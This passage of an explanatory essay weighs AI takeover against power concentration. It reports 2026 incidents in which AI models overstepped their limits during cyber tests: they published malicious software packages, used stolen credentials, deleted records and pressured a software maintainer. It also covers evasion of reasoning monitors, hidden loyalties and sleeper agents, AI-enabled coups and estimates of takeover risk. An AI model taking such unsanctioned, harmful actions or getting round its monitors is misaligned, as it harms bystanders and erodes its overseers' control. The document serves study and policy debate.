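The word "secure" in step 5 could also mean either "make reasonably safe", which may leave time afterwards for other things, or "make certain", in which case the later work may never begin.

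### How well developers controlled their models in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 gave direct evidence about control. In September, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' task was to retrieve a secret from a practice machine. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access.

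In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 needed a phone number to set up an email account and tried to get cryptocurrency to buy one. When that failed, it found a free email provider, opened an account with PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and published three versions of a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and one leaked credentials that the model used to get into a real security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack because the company shared a name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

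Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later decided that this description was too generous. Mythos 5's reasoning favoured whatever conclusion let it continue, and its behaviour changed little until the evidence that the internet was real became unambiguous. Anthropic identified two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness.

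Another incident occurred in July, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attack caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of the institute's 43 runs.

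In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the July attack in simulation and added to the model's notes evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With more evidence, Mythos 5 was more likely to say, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every run they observed, even with 16 such additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models they compared showed a similar gap between answers and behaviour.

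The institute's researchers also put eight models through 100 simulated security challenges and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
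| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column matters as much as the one before it. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, mostly because it ran into obstacles or expected to. A more capable model with the same dispositions might well have gone further.

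Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, but this may partly be because they are better at recognising tests. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, and the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement reflects better alignment. The results also vary a lot between simulations. In Anthropic's replication of its incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, whereas in the institute's test they delivered an attack 1 per cent of the time or less. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89 per cent of runs it stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

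This is strong evidence that developers could not reliably make their models respect limits on long, difficult tasks, but much weaker evidence about takeover. Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents that the models coordinated with each other, tried to evade oversight or had goals beyond the assigned exercise. In Bales's terms, their goals were narrow. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where Claude isn't told to carry out a cyberattack, and UK AISI reported in August that it had no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

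Still, one detail resembles the power-seeking predicted in the takeover argument, though on a tiny scale. Mythos 5 looked for money, accounts and credentials because they would help it finish a narrow task. The findings on oversight are also worrying. Although Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught this sort of behaviour, a different monitor, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning made a persuasive case that nothing was real. Checks before release hadn't revealed the problem either.

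The cause is unclear. Karnofsky expects trial-and-error training to reward the wrong behaviour by accident. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect the cause is training that favours finishing the task, though they call their evidence indirect. Anthropic found biased reasoning in its training runs, but it didn't become more common as training went on.

The incidents are also relevant to the dependence argument. Mythos 5 pursued its assigned task with great persistence and little regard for bystanders. Someone planning a coup could tolerate that behaviour, but would worry about a model that sometimes ignores a direct order not to attack.

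### Estimates of the chance of takeover

Nobody can measure the probability of takeover as an engineer measures the failure rate of a pump. Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* splits the question into six steps and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened:

- by 2070, people can build AI that plans strategically and has advanced capabilities (65 per cent);
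- they have strong incentives to build it (80 per cent);
- aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use (40 per cent);
- some misaligned systems seek power in highly damaging ways (65 per cent);
- this grows until nearly all of humanity has lost power (40 per cent);
- the result is an existential catastrophe (95 per cent).

Multiplying these gives about 5 per cent. A year later Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

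This method lets readers see which steps they disagree with. By late 2026 the first two steps look close to certain, and setting both to 100 per cent while leaving the rest alone gives an overall probability of about 10 per cent. Keeping his original figures for those two but raising each of the next three to 80 per cent gives about 25 per cent. However, the inputs are still one person's judgement, and the result changes a lot when several of them shift together.

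*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers from late 2023. Some respondents estimated the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and their median answer was 10 per cent. Others estimated the chance that AI would cause the same outcome for any reason, and their median was 5 per cent. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because the second question includes everything in the first. The survey shows that many researchers took the danger seriously, but the exact percentages probably reflect the wording of the questions as much as any settled belief.

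Both estimates predate the 2026 incidents. MacAskill's more recent figure of roughly 80 per cent for Surviving implies about a 20 per cent risk of near-total loss, but that risk covers every cause, and the figure is also a judgement.

The choice between these numbers has a limited effect on the ordering. A project that is useful only if people keep control, such as a better way to share the benefits, keeps 95 per cent of its expected value at a 5 per cent risk of takeover and half at a 50 per cent risk. It becomes close to worthless only if takeover is nearly certain, so the preemption argument can't justify neglecting everything else without a very high estimate of that risk.

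### If nobody can control superintelligence

Some people have a very high estimate because they think control is impossible. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) argued that people cannot fully control advanced AI. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out a later version of his case as a list of premises. On this view, permanent safety is like a perpetual motion machine. It would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a hundred years or more, while the software changed itself and could store parts of its code in places nobody could check. He also argues that mathematical verification can approach certainty but never reach it, and that one failure would be final.

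*Against Coercion* (2026) adds that good behaviour proves little, because people can't tell real compliance from strategic imitation, and that forcing a system to comply makes it better at deception. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) also raises the concern that work on an insoluble problem takes effort away from other problems.

If they are right, the first step is not to build superintelligence at all. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) calls for people to "close the gates" to both AGI and superintelligence and instead build what he calls Tool AI, which he expects to bring extraordinary benefits without replacing people. This would *avoid* the alignment problem, in Carlsmith's sense, rather than solve it.

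One reply is that control remains an open research problem. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats it as one, even for systems that actively try to undermine their controls. It proposes research on how weaker systems could oversee stronger ones, how to contain dangerous systems, and how to combine several methods and estimate the chance that they work together. Proposing this research isn't evidence that it will succeed.

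A better reply is that the impossibility arguments are mostly about guarantees, and people rarely have guarantees about anything. Suppose the risk of losing control is 1 per cent a year for ever. The chance of getting through a century is about 37 per cent, and over a long enough future failure is virtually certain, as Yampolskiy fears. But if the risk starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every decade, the chance of never losing control is about 82 per cent. People could therefore keep control indefinitely despite some risk at the start, as long as that risk falls fast enough, perhaps because they use each generation of AI to make the next one safer.

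The main disagreement is over whether the risk would fall like that. Engineers make aircraft safe out of imperfect parts by adding backups, which works because the parts usually fail independently. A superintelligence trying to escape could look for a single weakness that all the backups share. A person can favour holding off on superintelligence just because no one has shown how to prevent this, even without proof that control is impossible.

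That policy would change what "control first" means in practice. In Altman's two steps, people first solve alignment and then spread power and benefits. If they can't solve alignment, the second step never begins, and they would have to share the power and benefits of weaker AI while still preventing anyone from building stronger AI.

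## How aligned AI could still concentrate power in a few hands

Even if people solve the alignment problem in the narrow sense, so that AI systems reliably do what their operators intend, those operators might include a president, a general or the head of an AI company who intends to rule everyone else. In April 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published a Forethought report on how this could lead to an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes state power by relying on AI instead of human supporters. They think this could happen even in an established democracy.

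### Why coups have needed helpers

In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist politician, chancellor of Germany. Civil servants refused to carry out his orders, workers went on a general strike, and he gave up within a week. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but special forces wouldn't storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed in three days. Both groups of plotters had plenty of weapons but too few people willing to follow their orders.

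A coup doesn't need majority support. Davidson et al. point out that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the rest of the army stayed out of it. But those battalions still have to follow orders, and afterwards the new ruler needs people to collect taxes and run the power stations. Any of these people can refuse, so a ruler has to keep many of them content.

This dependence also makes dictatorships govern badly. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026) describes how a general who wins wars is also well placed to overthrow the dictator, so dictators have usually hired for loyalty and put up with incompetence. AI might let them have both loyalty and competence, by watching subordinates more closely or by replacing them.

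Using AI to monitor officials has limits because the officials can resist. A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Officials objected to the monitoring, and in 2019 local governments began to abandon the system. If AI replaced the officials, none would be left to object. Gunitsky reports that the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates has announced that AI agents will take over half of federal government operations within two years. He also quotes the head of the Russian broadcaster RT, who is pleased that some of her news anchors are AI-generated and need no salary. These anchors also can't protest on air, as a Russian television employee did in 2022 by walking onto the set with an anti-war sign.

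### Loyal workers, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three features of advanced AI that would make coups easier. They mean systems that surpass the best human experts at the skills a coup requires, such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking.

The most obvious way is for a leader to make an entire AI workforce loyal to himself alone. Soldiers can refuse an unlawful order, but a robot obeys whoever its designers set it up to obey. Armed forces would probably be cautious about replacing soldiers with robots, but an arms race could rush them, and a powerful head of state could insist that his own commands take priority over the law. Even without robots, an elected president could use AI in the civil service to run surveillance, censorship and propaganda and to identify opponents, until he had in effect carried out a coup while in office.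 Strikes would lose their force once AI could do the strikers' jobs. He could eventually replace his own supporters with AI too, so that even the people who put him in power could no longer constrain him.

An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve the law and the public while secretly working for one person. Davidson and his co-authors think the leaders of AI projects pose the greatest risk here, especially if they have already replaced most of their employees with AI. Without any other human knowing, a chief executive could tell these AI workers to build the loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation would then build it into the next, until the armed forces bought a system that obeyed the chief executive. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that conceal a goal until they get a chance to act on it. This shows that hidden loyalties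 are possible, but not that one would survive several generations of models and a military's own tests.

Exclusive access is dangerous even if nobody tampers with the models. A few executives or officials could keep the best systems to themselves, perhaps for security reasons, and the leading project could pull far ahead of its rivals once AI did most of the research. This small group could then hack into the army's existing robots, or develop new weapons without human engineers who might alert the press. It could also use AI for ordinary politics, such as writing propaganda or finding gaps in a constitution, and a president who wanted to postpone an election might find such legal help more useful than drones.

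An online post presenting the report ends with a short story that combines all three. Nathan Reeves runs a US government project to build superintelligence and gradually replaces its researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He begins to fear that the Pentagon will misuse the technology. An AI adviser that only he can consult suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him, and each generation passes this loyalty on to the next. The armed forces adopt these systems. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, robots surround the White House and Reeves declares himself head of state, without having to persuade a single soldier. He doesn't start out planning to seize power, so careful vetting when the government hired him might have found nothing wrong.

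### The coup beside the takeover

Davidson and his co-authors' threat model has the same steps as the usual one for AI takeover.

| Step | AI takeover | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People develop superhuman AI | People develop superhuman AI |
| 2 | The AI is misaligned and seeks power | A small group controls the AI |
| 3 | The AI seizes power for itself | The AI seizes power for the group |

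The AI would use much the same methods in step 3 whether it was working for itself or for a person, so some of the same defences apply. Tests for concealed goals could catch a model that serves itself or one that serves the developer's chief executive. Strong security around training makes it harder for either kind of model to arise.

They differ at step 2. Alignment research tries to prevent AI from having goals its operators didn't intend, but it does nothing about operators who intend the wrong thing. The evidence also differs, because takeover requires AI systems to develop a motive that philosophers such as Bales doubt they will have, whereas some humans clearly want power and would keep it for life if they could. The uncertain part of a coup is whether a few of them could get control of sufficiently powerful AI before everyone else noticed and stopped them.

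Some people think the distinction between human and AI takeovers matters less than it seems. *New 80k problem profile*, a post announcing an article on power concentration by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports the complaint that most takeovers would involve both human and AI power-seeking and would be hard to classify as they happened. The complaint has some merit. Someone staging a coup has to give AI systems unusual freedom, and can't ask many people to supervise them because most people would oppose the plot. If those systems have aims of their own, they would then have an excellent opportunity to pursue those aims.

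### The engineers a dictator would still need

Gunitsky doubts that dictators can escape their dependence on other people. In an article with the security expert Bruce Schneier, he argues that a ruler who automates his helpers' work replaces a large group of unreliable people with a much smaller one, the engineers who maintain the AI. These engineers decide which warnings reach the ruler, and he can't judge their work. If a rival marched on the capital, they could delay the alerts by a few hours. Gunitsky and Schneier call them digital praetorians, after the Roman guards who protected emperors and sometimes deserted them.

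Most autocracies would also have to rent their AI from abroad. OpenAI and Oracle will operate the giant data centre planned for Abu Dhabi, so the Emirates' automated government would depend partly on decisions made in Washington.

Other researchers also doubt that AI would make a dictator all-powerful. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that AI has inherent weaknesses as a tool of repression. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, says that AI gives repressive governments scale, speed and efficiency, but also helps activists organise and makes corruption harder to hide.

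These are good reasons to expect dictators to have trouble with the AI of 2026, but they may not hold for much longer. Engineers have power only while the systems need them, and in the Reeves story the researchers are the first people to go. Gunitsky assumes that AI will need human staff for the foreseeable future, though he mentions that a prominent AI researcher told him otherwise. Activists benefit only if they can use AI roughly as good as the government's, which exclusive access would prevent. Even if a dictator had to share power with a dozen indispensable engineers, it would still be concentrated in a few hands.

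### What the proposed safeguards would block

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose measures for developers and governments. The table below pairs the main ones with the route to power each would close.

| Safeguard | What it would block |
|---|---|
| Developers train models to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and put similar limits in government contracts | A leader openly ordering AI workers to seize power |
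| AI systems that do AI research refuse to insert hidden loyalties or get around security | A chief executive using AI staff to corrupt the next generation of models |
| Several independent groups try to make the models break these rules | Rules that exist only on paper |
| Auditors examine the models, their training data and the training code | Hidden loyalties that someone has already inserted |
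| Security holds even against senior executives | Insiders tampering with training or using a copy without safeguards |
| Developers share what their models can do, what rules the models follow and how the company uses its computing power | A secret lead or a secret project |
| Several independent bodies get access to the best capabilities | One group having abilities that nobody else can match |
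| Armed forces buy AI from several suppliers, and no one person directs enough of it to stage a coup | One corrupted supplier or one commander taking over the army |
| The legislature and the executive both build up technical expertise | A head of government overseeing the technology alone |

They also want governments to make the developers' measures compulsory, ban partisan uses of government AI, and avoid centralising development in a single project unless other risks require it.

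Rules for models work only when the models follow them. In the UK AISI simulations, Mythos 5 sometimes attacked even when told not to. A rule against helping with coups might be just as unreliable, and a plotter could keep asking until a model agreed. The table therefore has a separate row for testing.

The rules also depend on whose intentions the AI serves. An AI general might refuse a president's order to close parliament because its designers trained it to follow the law. It would then be aligned with its designers but not with the president, who is its operator. This protects the country from the president but not from designers who want power themselves. Guarding against them requires audits and security that works even against executives.

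The most obvious objection to these safeguards is that a powerful leader would remove them first. Davidson and his co-authors accept that this could happen, but reply that no single leader can remove some of them, such as limits that a supplier enforces technically, and that others would be politically damaging to abolish once people were used to them. They also think that many leaders would consider seizing power only if an easy chance arose. If so, a safeguard might stop these leaders even if a more determined one could defeat it.

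Davidson and his co-authors say the safeguards must be in place by the time AI can meaningfully help with a coup. Since a coup needs only partial alignment, that point could come well before anyone has solved alignment for superintelligence. Passing laws or rewriting military contracts can take years, so even someone who thinks loss of control is the worse danger has a reason to start working to prevent concentrated power now.

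### How likely is it?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), published in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026 by an author who posts as nonplus, estimates about a 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. If there is only a 50 per cent chance that both conditions hold, the figure falls to about 12 per cent.

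More than half of that risk involves heads of government. The two largest routes nonplus lists are an autocracy pulling ahead of democratic countries in AI, and a democracy's elected leader joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only company leaders add up to about 8 per cent, roughly a third of the total. This figure is lower mainly because officials in a company's own government can watch its power grow and block it.

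These numbers mix gut estimates with the output of a simple model, but the model's inputs are also gut estimates, of narrower questions. The output is sensitive to those inputs. Suppose, for example, that there's a 30 per cent chance that a president wants to use AI to stay in power for good, a 40 per cent chance that a leading company agrees to help, and a 50 per cent chance that the courts, the legislature and the army fail to stop them. The chance of the whole sequence is 6 per cent, but it rises to 14 per cent if we raise each guess by a third and falls below 2 per cent if we cut each by a third. The model makes it easier to see which guess someone disagrees with, but it doesn't add evidence for the guesses.

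nonplus calls the ranges wide, and they can't support much precision. They do support the claim that the danger deserves serious work, because even a quarter of 23 per cent would be an alarming chance of losing self-government. They also give a reason, though a weaker one, to worry more about heads of government than about company leaders acting alone.

These estimates are too imprecise to settle whether control or avoiding concentrated power should come first. If both failures are equally bad, the less likely condition comes first. nonplus's estimate suggests a chance of about 77 per cent of avoiding concentrated power, against the 80 per cent chance of keeping control in the three-condition example. That would put avoiding concentrated power first, but nobody can estimate either number to within three percentage points. The threshold of 25 people also excludes rule by a party of two hundred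 families, which most of its subjects would consider concentrated power.

### Whether a company could overpower a state

nonplus's low figure for company leaders assumes that the government notices in time and is still stronger than the company. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, explains how both assumptions could fail.

Cotra observes that people increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI. Models can now find so many weaknesses in important software that developers need AI to fix them in time. The same could happen with financial fraud, propaganda and eventually drones. This dependence is tolerable while several companies sell systems of similar quality, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do, because each company's AI can check the others'.

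An intelligence explosion could end that balance. These companies have been within a few months of each other, which is a small gap at ordinary speeds. But if AI made research 20 times faster, a three-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace. Cotra thinks there's a good chance that the leader would quickly develop AI vastly more powerful than anything its competitors had. If that company were Anthropic, competitors' AIs might be too weak to protect people from Claude, leaving them to rely on Claude itself.

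The company could use this position in two ways. It could sell its AI to the police and the armed forces but train it to obey the chief executive, which would be like having foreign double agents run the government. Or it could keep its AI to itself and use it to develop weapons, which Cotra thinks could plausibly threaten even the US military if progress were fast enough.

Cotra has a proposal for each of these two possibilities. The law could require companies to sell any model they use internally, so that no company had exclusive access. It could also require them to train models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop the chief executive from secretly training them to do something else. An outside body would need to verify compliance with both requirements. Cotra also considers trying to keep several companies level, but a tighter race would leave less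 time for alignment.

A reader, Linch, replied that the government is much more likely to nationalise AI companies, partly or fully, and let the executive branch decide what their models are aligned to. This is closer to nonplus's view. Cotra's and nonplus's analyses are compatible, because Cotra describes what could happen if AI improves very fast, and nonplus estimates how often a company would succeed. Their main disagreement is whether officials would act in the months before the company's lead became overwhelming.

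### Companies and the American government in 2026

Several events in 2026 suggest that the American government can restrain an AI company more easily than the company can restrain it. In June, as Gunitsky recounts, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models. The government didn't need soldiers or a new law to make Anthropic comply, and the company shut off both models for every customer until the department lifted the order on 30 June.

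The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested whether a company could restrain the government. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026). But in August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's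 speech.

A leader planning a coup while in office would also want autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and Davidson and his co-authors propose limits in government contracts as one safeguard. Nothing in the dispute suggests that the Pentagon was planning a coup, but the dispute shows that a company can face serious consequences for insisting on such limits, and that a government that dislikes one supplier's terms can look for another.

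The appeals court's majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The argument has some merit, because a company that can change how the army's AI behaves could give it a hidden loyalty. But a company with no such influence can't stop a president from using the AI against the legislature. Moving control from the company to the president therefore protects against the company but makes the president more dangerous. The courts are a better check because they can rule against either. Here, though, they reached opposite results under different laws, and they moved slowly compared with how fast Cotra thinks a lead could grow.

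On 29 September, four days after the appeals ruling, President Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company agreed to set up internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to check that the controls work, and have a committee of its board evaluate the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The commitment also asks for a team to prevent unintended intrusions into other people's systems.

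The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*). Constitutions usually give somebody the power to enforce them, but Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, objects that no public authority receives the audits or can punish a company that ignores them. The accord's text does say that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

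Independent audits could help prevent coups if the auditors looked for hidden loyalties. But an auditor who reports to the board is a poor check on a chief executive who controls it. Mark Zuckerberg, who holds most of the shareholder votes at Meta, said the reports would go to each company's own directors. Trump also said he would name someone to oversee the agreement, and suggested a committee of about ten people. An overseer appointed by the president might restrain a company acting alone, but would do little about a president and a company acting together, which is one of nonplus's two largest routes.

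Görgen also describes how, in mid-2026, OpenAI's agents got into websites belonging to the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the country's financial markets. OpenAI didn't notice the intrusions; researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, found them. The agents weren't part of a plot, but the episode makes it harder to assume that officials would spot a company that was trying to hide something.

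### Where legitimate power ends

Reeves's coup is illegitimate on any definition. It is harder to judge a concentration of power in which nobody breaks the law.

An elected leader could use AI to get rid of opponents one legal step at a time. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* calls this autocratisation and gives the example of using better surveillance and law enforcement to subdue the opposition. The legislature might vote for each of these powers. In a subtler case that Hadshar described in an interview with 80,000 Hours, elections continue and voters choose whichever candidate offers them the most. Everyone is getting richer, so few people complain, but a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else hears and believes.

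*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* focuses on the result, namely whether AI has let a small group severely disempower most people in a way that becomes "structurally entrenched". This test would cover the oligarchs, whereas a test of means alone would condemn only Reeves. But it could identify them too late, since the surest sign that power has become entrenched is that attempts to remove it fail.

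A more practical test is whether people outside the group could still take the power back. In Hadshar's example, that depends on whether voters could find out what the oligarchs had decided and elect someone who would reverse it, and whether the government's AI systems would then obey the new leader. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who conducted the interview, lists two measures Hadshar favours that would help people take power back: giving several branches of government access to the best AI, and building AI tools that help people make sense of the world.

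The hardest case is an elected government that gains a decisive lead over every other country. Power is still fairly spread out today. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* reports that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1 per cent. That could change if a democracy's companies built superintelligence a year before anyone else and no other country could resist that democracy's demands.

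A democratic government that develops advanced AI first breaks no rule and has a real mandate from its voters, but that mandate covers only the people it represents and lasts only until the next election. If the country is the United States, more than 95 per cent of humanity has no vote. The lead may not stay under democratic control at home either, because fewer people can refuse a government that no longer needs foreign allies or many of its own soldiers and taxpayers. Davidson thinks someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to start with a coup in the country that leads in AI.

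It therefore makes sense to judge such a government by how it uses its lead. Sharing access and accepting treaties that others can enforce would leave the rest of the world able to refuse its demands. Using the lead to make its own position permanent would be illegitimate, even if every voter at home approved. A middle case is using the lead temporarily to stop a reckless AI project abroad. This is much easier to justify if the power expires on a fixed date and someone outside the government can enforce that date. Nobody could enforce it against an army of AI systems that obeyed only the head of government.

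## Whether rule by a few people would be better or worse than rule by AI

A ruler with an army like that might still govern well, and how well affects the order of the conditions. Score the best feasible future at 100, extinction at 0, and a future in which people keep control of AI and share power at 20. If a dictatorship would score 10 and an AI takeover 0, the dictatorship loses half as much as the takeover does. Removing a 1 per cent risk of dictatorship is then worth half as much as removing a 1 per cent risk of takeover. If the dictatorship would score only 2, it's worth nine-tenths as much. Avoiding concentrated power would then be almost as valuable as keeping control, and the choice between them would depend on which is likelier to fail and which is easier to improve. (Apart from the scale, the scores for dictatorship and takeover are the c and m of the three-condition formula.)

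Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report on coups, leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. He explains why in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note from January that he updated in May. Many people assume instead that a human ruler would be far better than a misaligned AI.

### The average person and the average AI

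Davidson first compares how well people and AI systems live up to human moral standards. Evolution favoured selfishness in our ancestors whenever they could get away with it, and people still often gain from selfishness during their own lives. Developers, by contrast, choose what to reward in an AI and can watch its behaviour far more closely than anyone can watch a child's. Davidson thought the models of early 2025 were kinder, more patient and more honest than most people. His claim is about what AI would do with power once it had it, and he doesn't conclude that AI won't seek power.

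A reader of the first version of the note collected experiments that loosely support this. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for human participants. But in repeated games, GPT-4 never cooperated again after a single betrayal. These are old models, and unlike the humans they had no money to lose.

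Another reader objected that good behaviour in training is weak evidence about the goals of an AI capable of taking over. Such an AI would behave well whatever its goals were, because good behaviour earns reward and keeps it in a position to act on those goals later.

Davidson worries more about the growing use of automatic scoring to train models on long tasks. This training rewards drives such as making steady progress and doing only what the task strictly requires. An AI with mainly these drives might use the future for something people would find worthless. Davidson expects some training in kindness to remain, so he thinks such an AI would waste large parts of the future but also create a lot of value.

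The 2026 incidents with Claude Mythos 5, which researchers tentatively blamed on training to finish tasks, fit this worry better than they fit his description of kind and humble models. Newer models behaved better, so the trend isn't clear.

### The ones who would take over

Average people don't take over the world, and presumably average AI systems wouldn't either, so we have to compare the people who would seize power with the AI systems that would. Davidson calls this conditioning on takeover, and it can reverse our ranking of human and AI rule.

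Suppose we give every possible ruler a mark out of ten for their values. Among possible AI systems, 60 per cent get a 9, 30 per cent get a 5 and 10 per cent get a 1, for an average of 7. Among people, 20 per cent get a 7, 60 per cent get a 5 and 20 per cent get a 3, for an average of 5. The AI systems have better values on average, but their marks are more spread out, because we know much less about what future AI will value than about what people value.

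Suppose that only those with a mark of 3 or less would seize power if they could. Every AI that takes over would then have a mark of 1, and every person a mark of 3. A human takeover would therefore be better than an AI takeover, even though the average human has a lower mark than the average AI. The table includes two other assumptions about who would seize power.

| Who would seize power if they could | Average mark of AI rulers | Average mark of human rulers |
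|---|---|---|
| Everyone, whatever their values | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Only those with 3 or less | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Only those with 5 or less | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 60% of those with 3 or less, 20% of those with 5, 10% of those with 7 or more | 5.0 | 4.2 |

Davidson drew a graph with a cut-off like the one in the second row, then decided that it was misleading. Whether someone seizes power depends mostly on how much they respect the law and other people's freedom and property, and less on their goals. A person with wonderful goals but without that respect might take over the world to achieve them. An AI takeover would therefore be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the AI accept human correction, but only moderate evidence that they had failed to give it good goals. In the last row, which is closer to this view, bad values make a takeover more likely but aren't necessary for one, and the AI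 rulers again do better than the human ones.

So the ranking depends on how closely bad values go with a willingness to seize power, and nobody has measured this for future AI.

There is at least some evidence about what human rulers would be like, and it isn't encouraging. Davidson expects those who seize power to score high on the "dark triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. People like this are often cruel because cruelty gets them something, and a ruler who already has everything would have less reason for it. But some people enjoy cruelty or want revenge. A human ruler might also make stupid and very damaging mistakes, such as mishandling threats from a rival, that an AI clever enough to take over would probably avoid. Davidson considers this very important, though a ruler who took an AI's advice could avoid them too.

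### Reasons to prefer a human ruler

Commenters on an online copy of Davidson's *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* mostly accepted that the question deserved more thought, but several thought human rule would be better in expectation. One said Davidson's own arguments supported that view.

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger replied that Davidson is right if alignment is easy and wrong if it's hard. When alignment is hard, an AI is more likely to take over, and its values will probably be worse if it does. This affects the comparison even for someone who doesn't know how hard alignment is. Suppose the easy and hard cases are equally likely, with a 5 per cent chance of takeover in the easy case and 45 per cent in the hard one. Nine out of ten takeovers then happen where alignment is hard. If the future under an AI ruler would score 15 out of 100 in the easy case and 0 in the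 hard one, the average score after a takeover is 1.5.

Another commenter pointed out that people deciding whether to work on alignment shouldn't use that average. Their work matters most where developers barely fail or barely succeed, and an AI that developers nearly aligned probably keeps some human values, so the takeover that an extra researcher prevents may be less bad than a typical one. Trammell applied the same reasoning to worlds rescued from catastrophe.

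The commenters also argued about whether AI would have goals that people could recognise. Davidson thinks it would, because people and AI learn to divide the world into similar concepts. One critic replied that neural networks often learn goals their trainers never intended. Another commenter answered that people can still understand an unintended goal. The critic agreed, and gave the example of a network that learned to identify measuring rulers instead of tumours, but expected the goals of more complex systems to be harder to put into human terms. Even if those goals were easy to understand, that would be little comfort, because an AI could pursue such a goal and still have no use for people.

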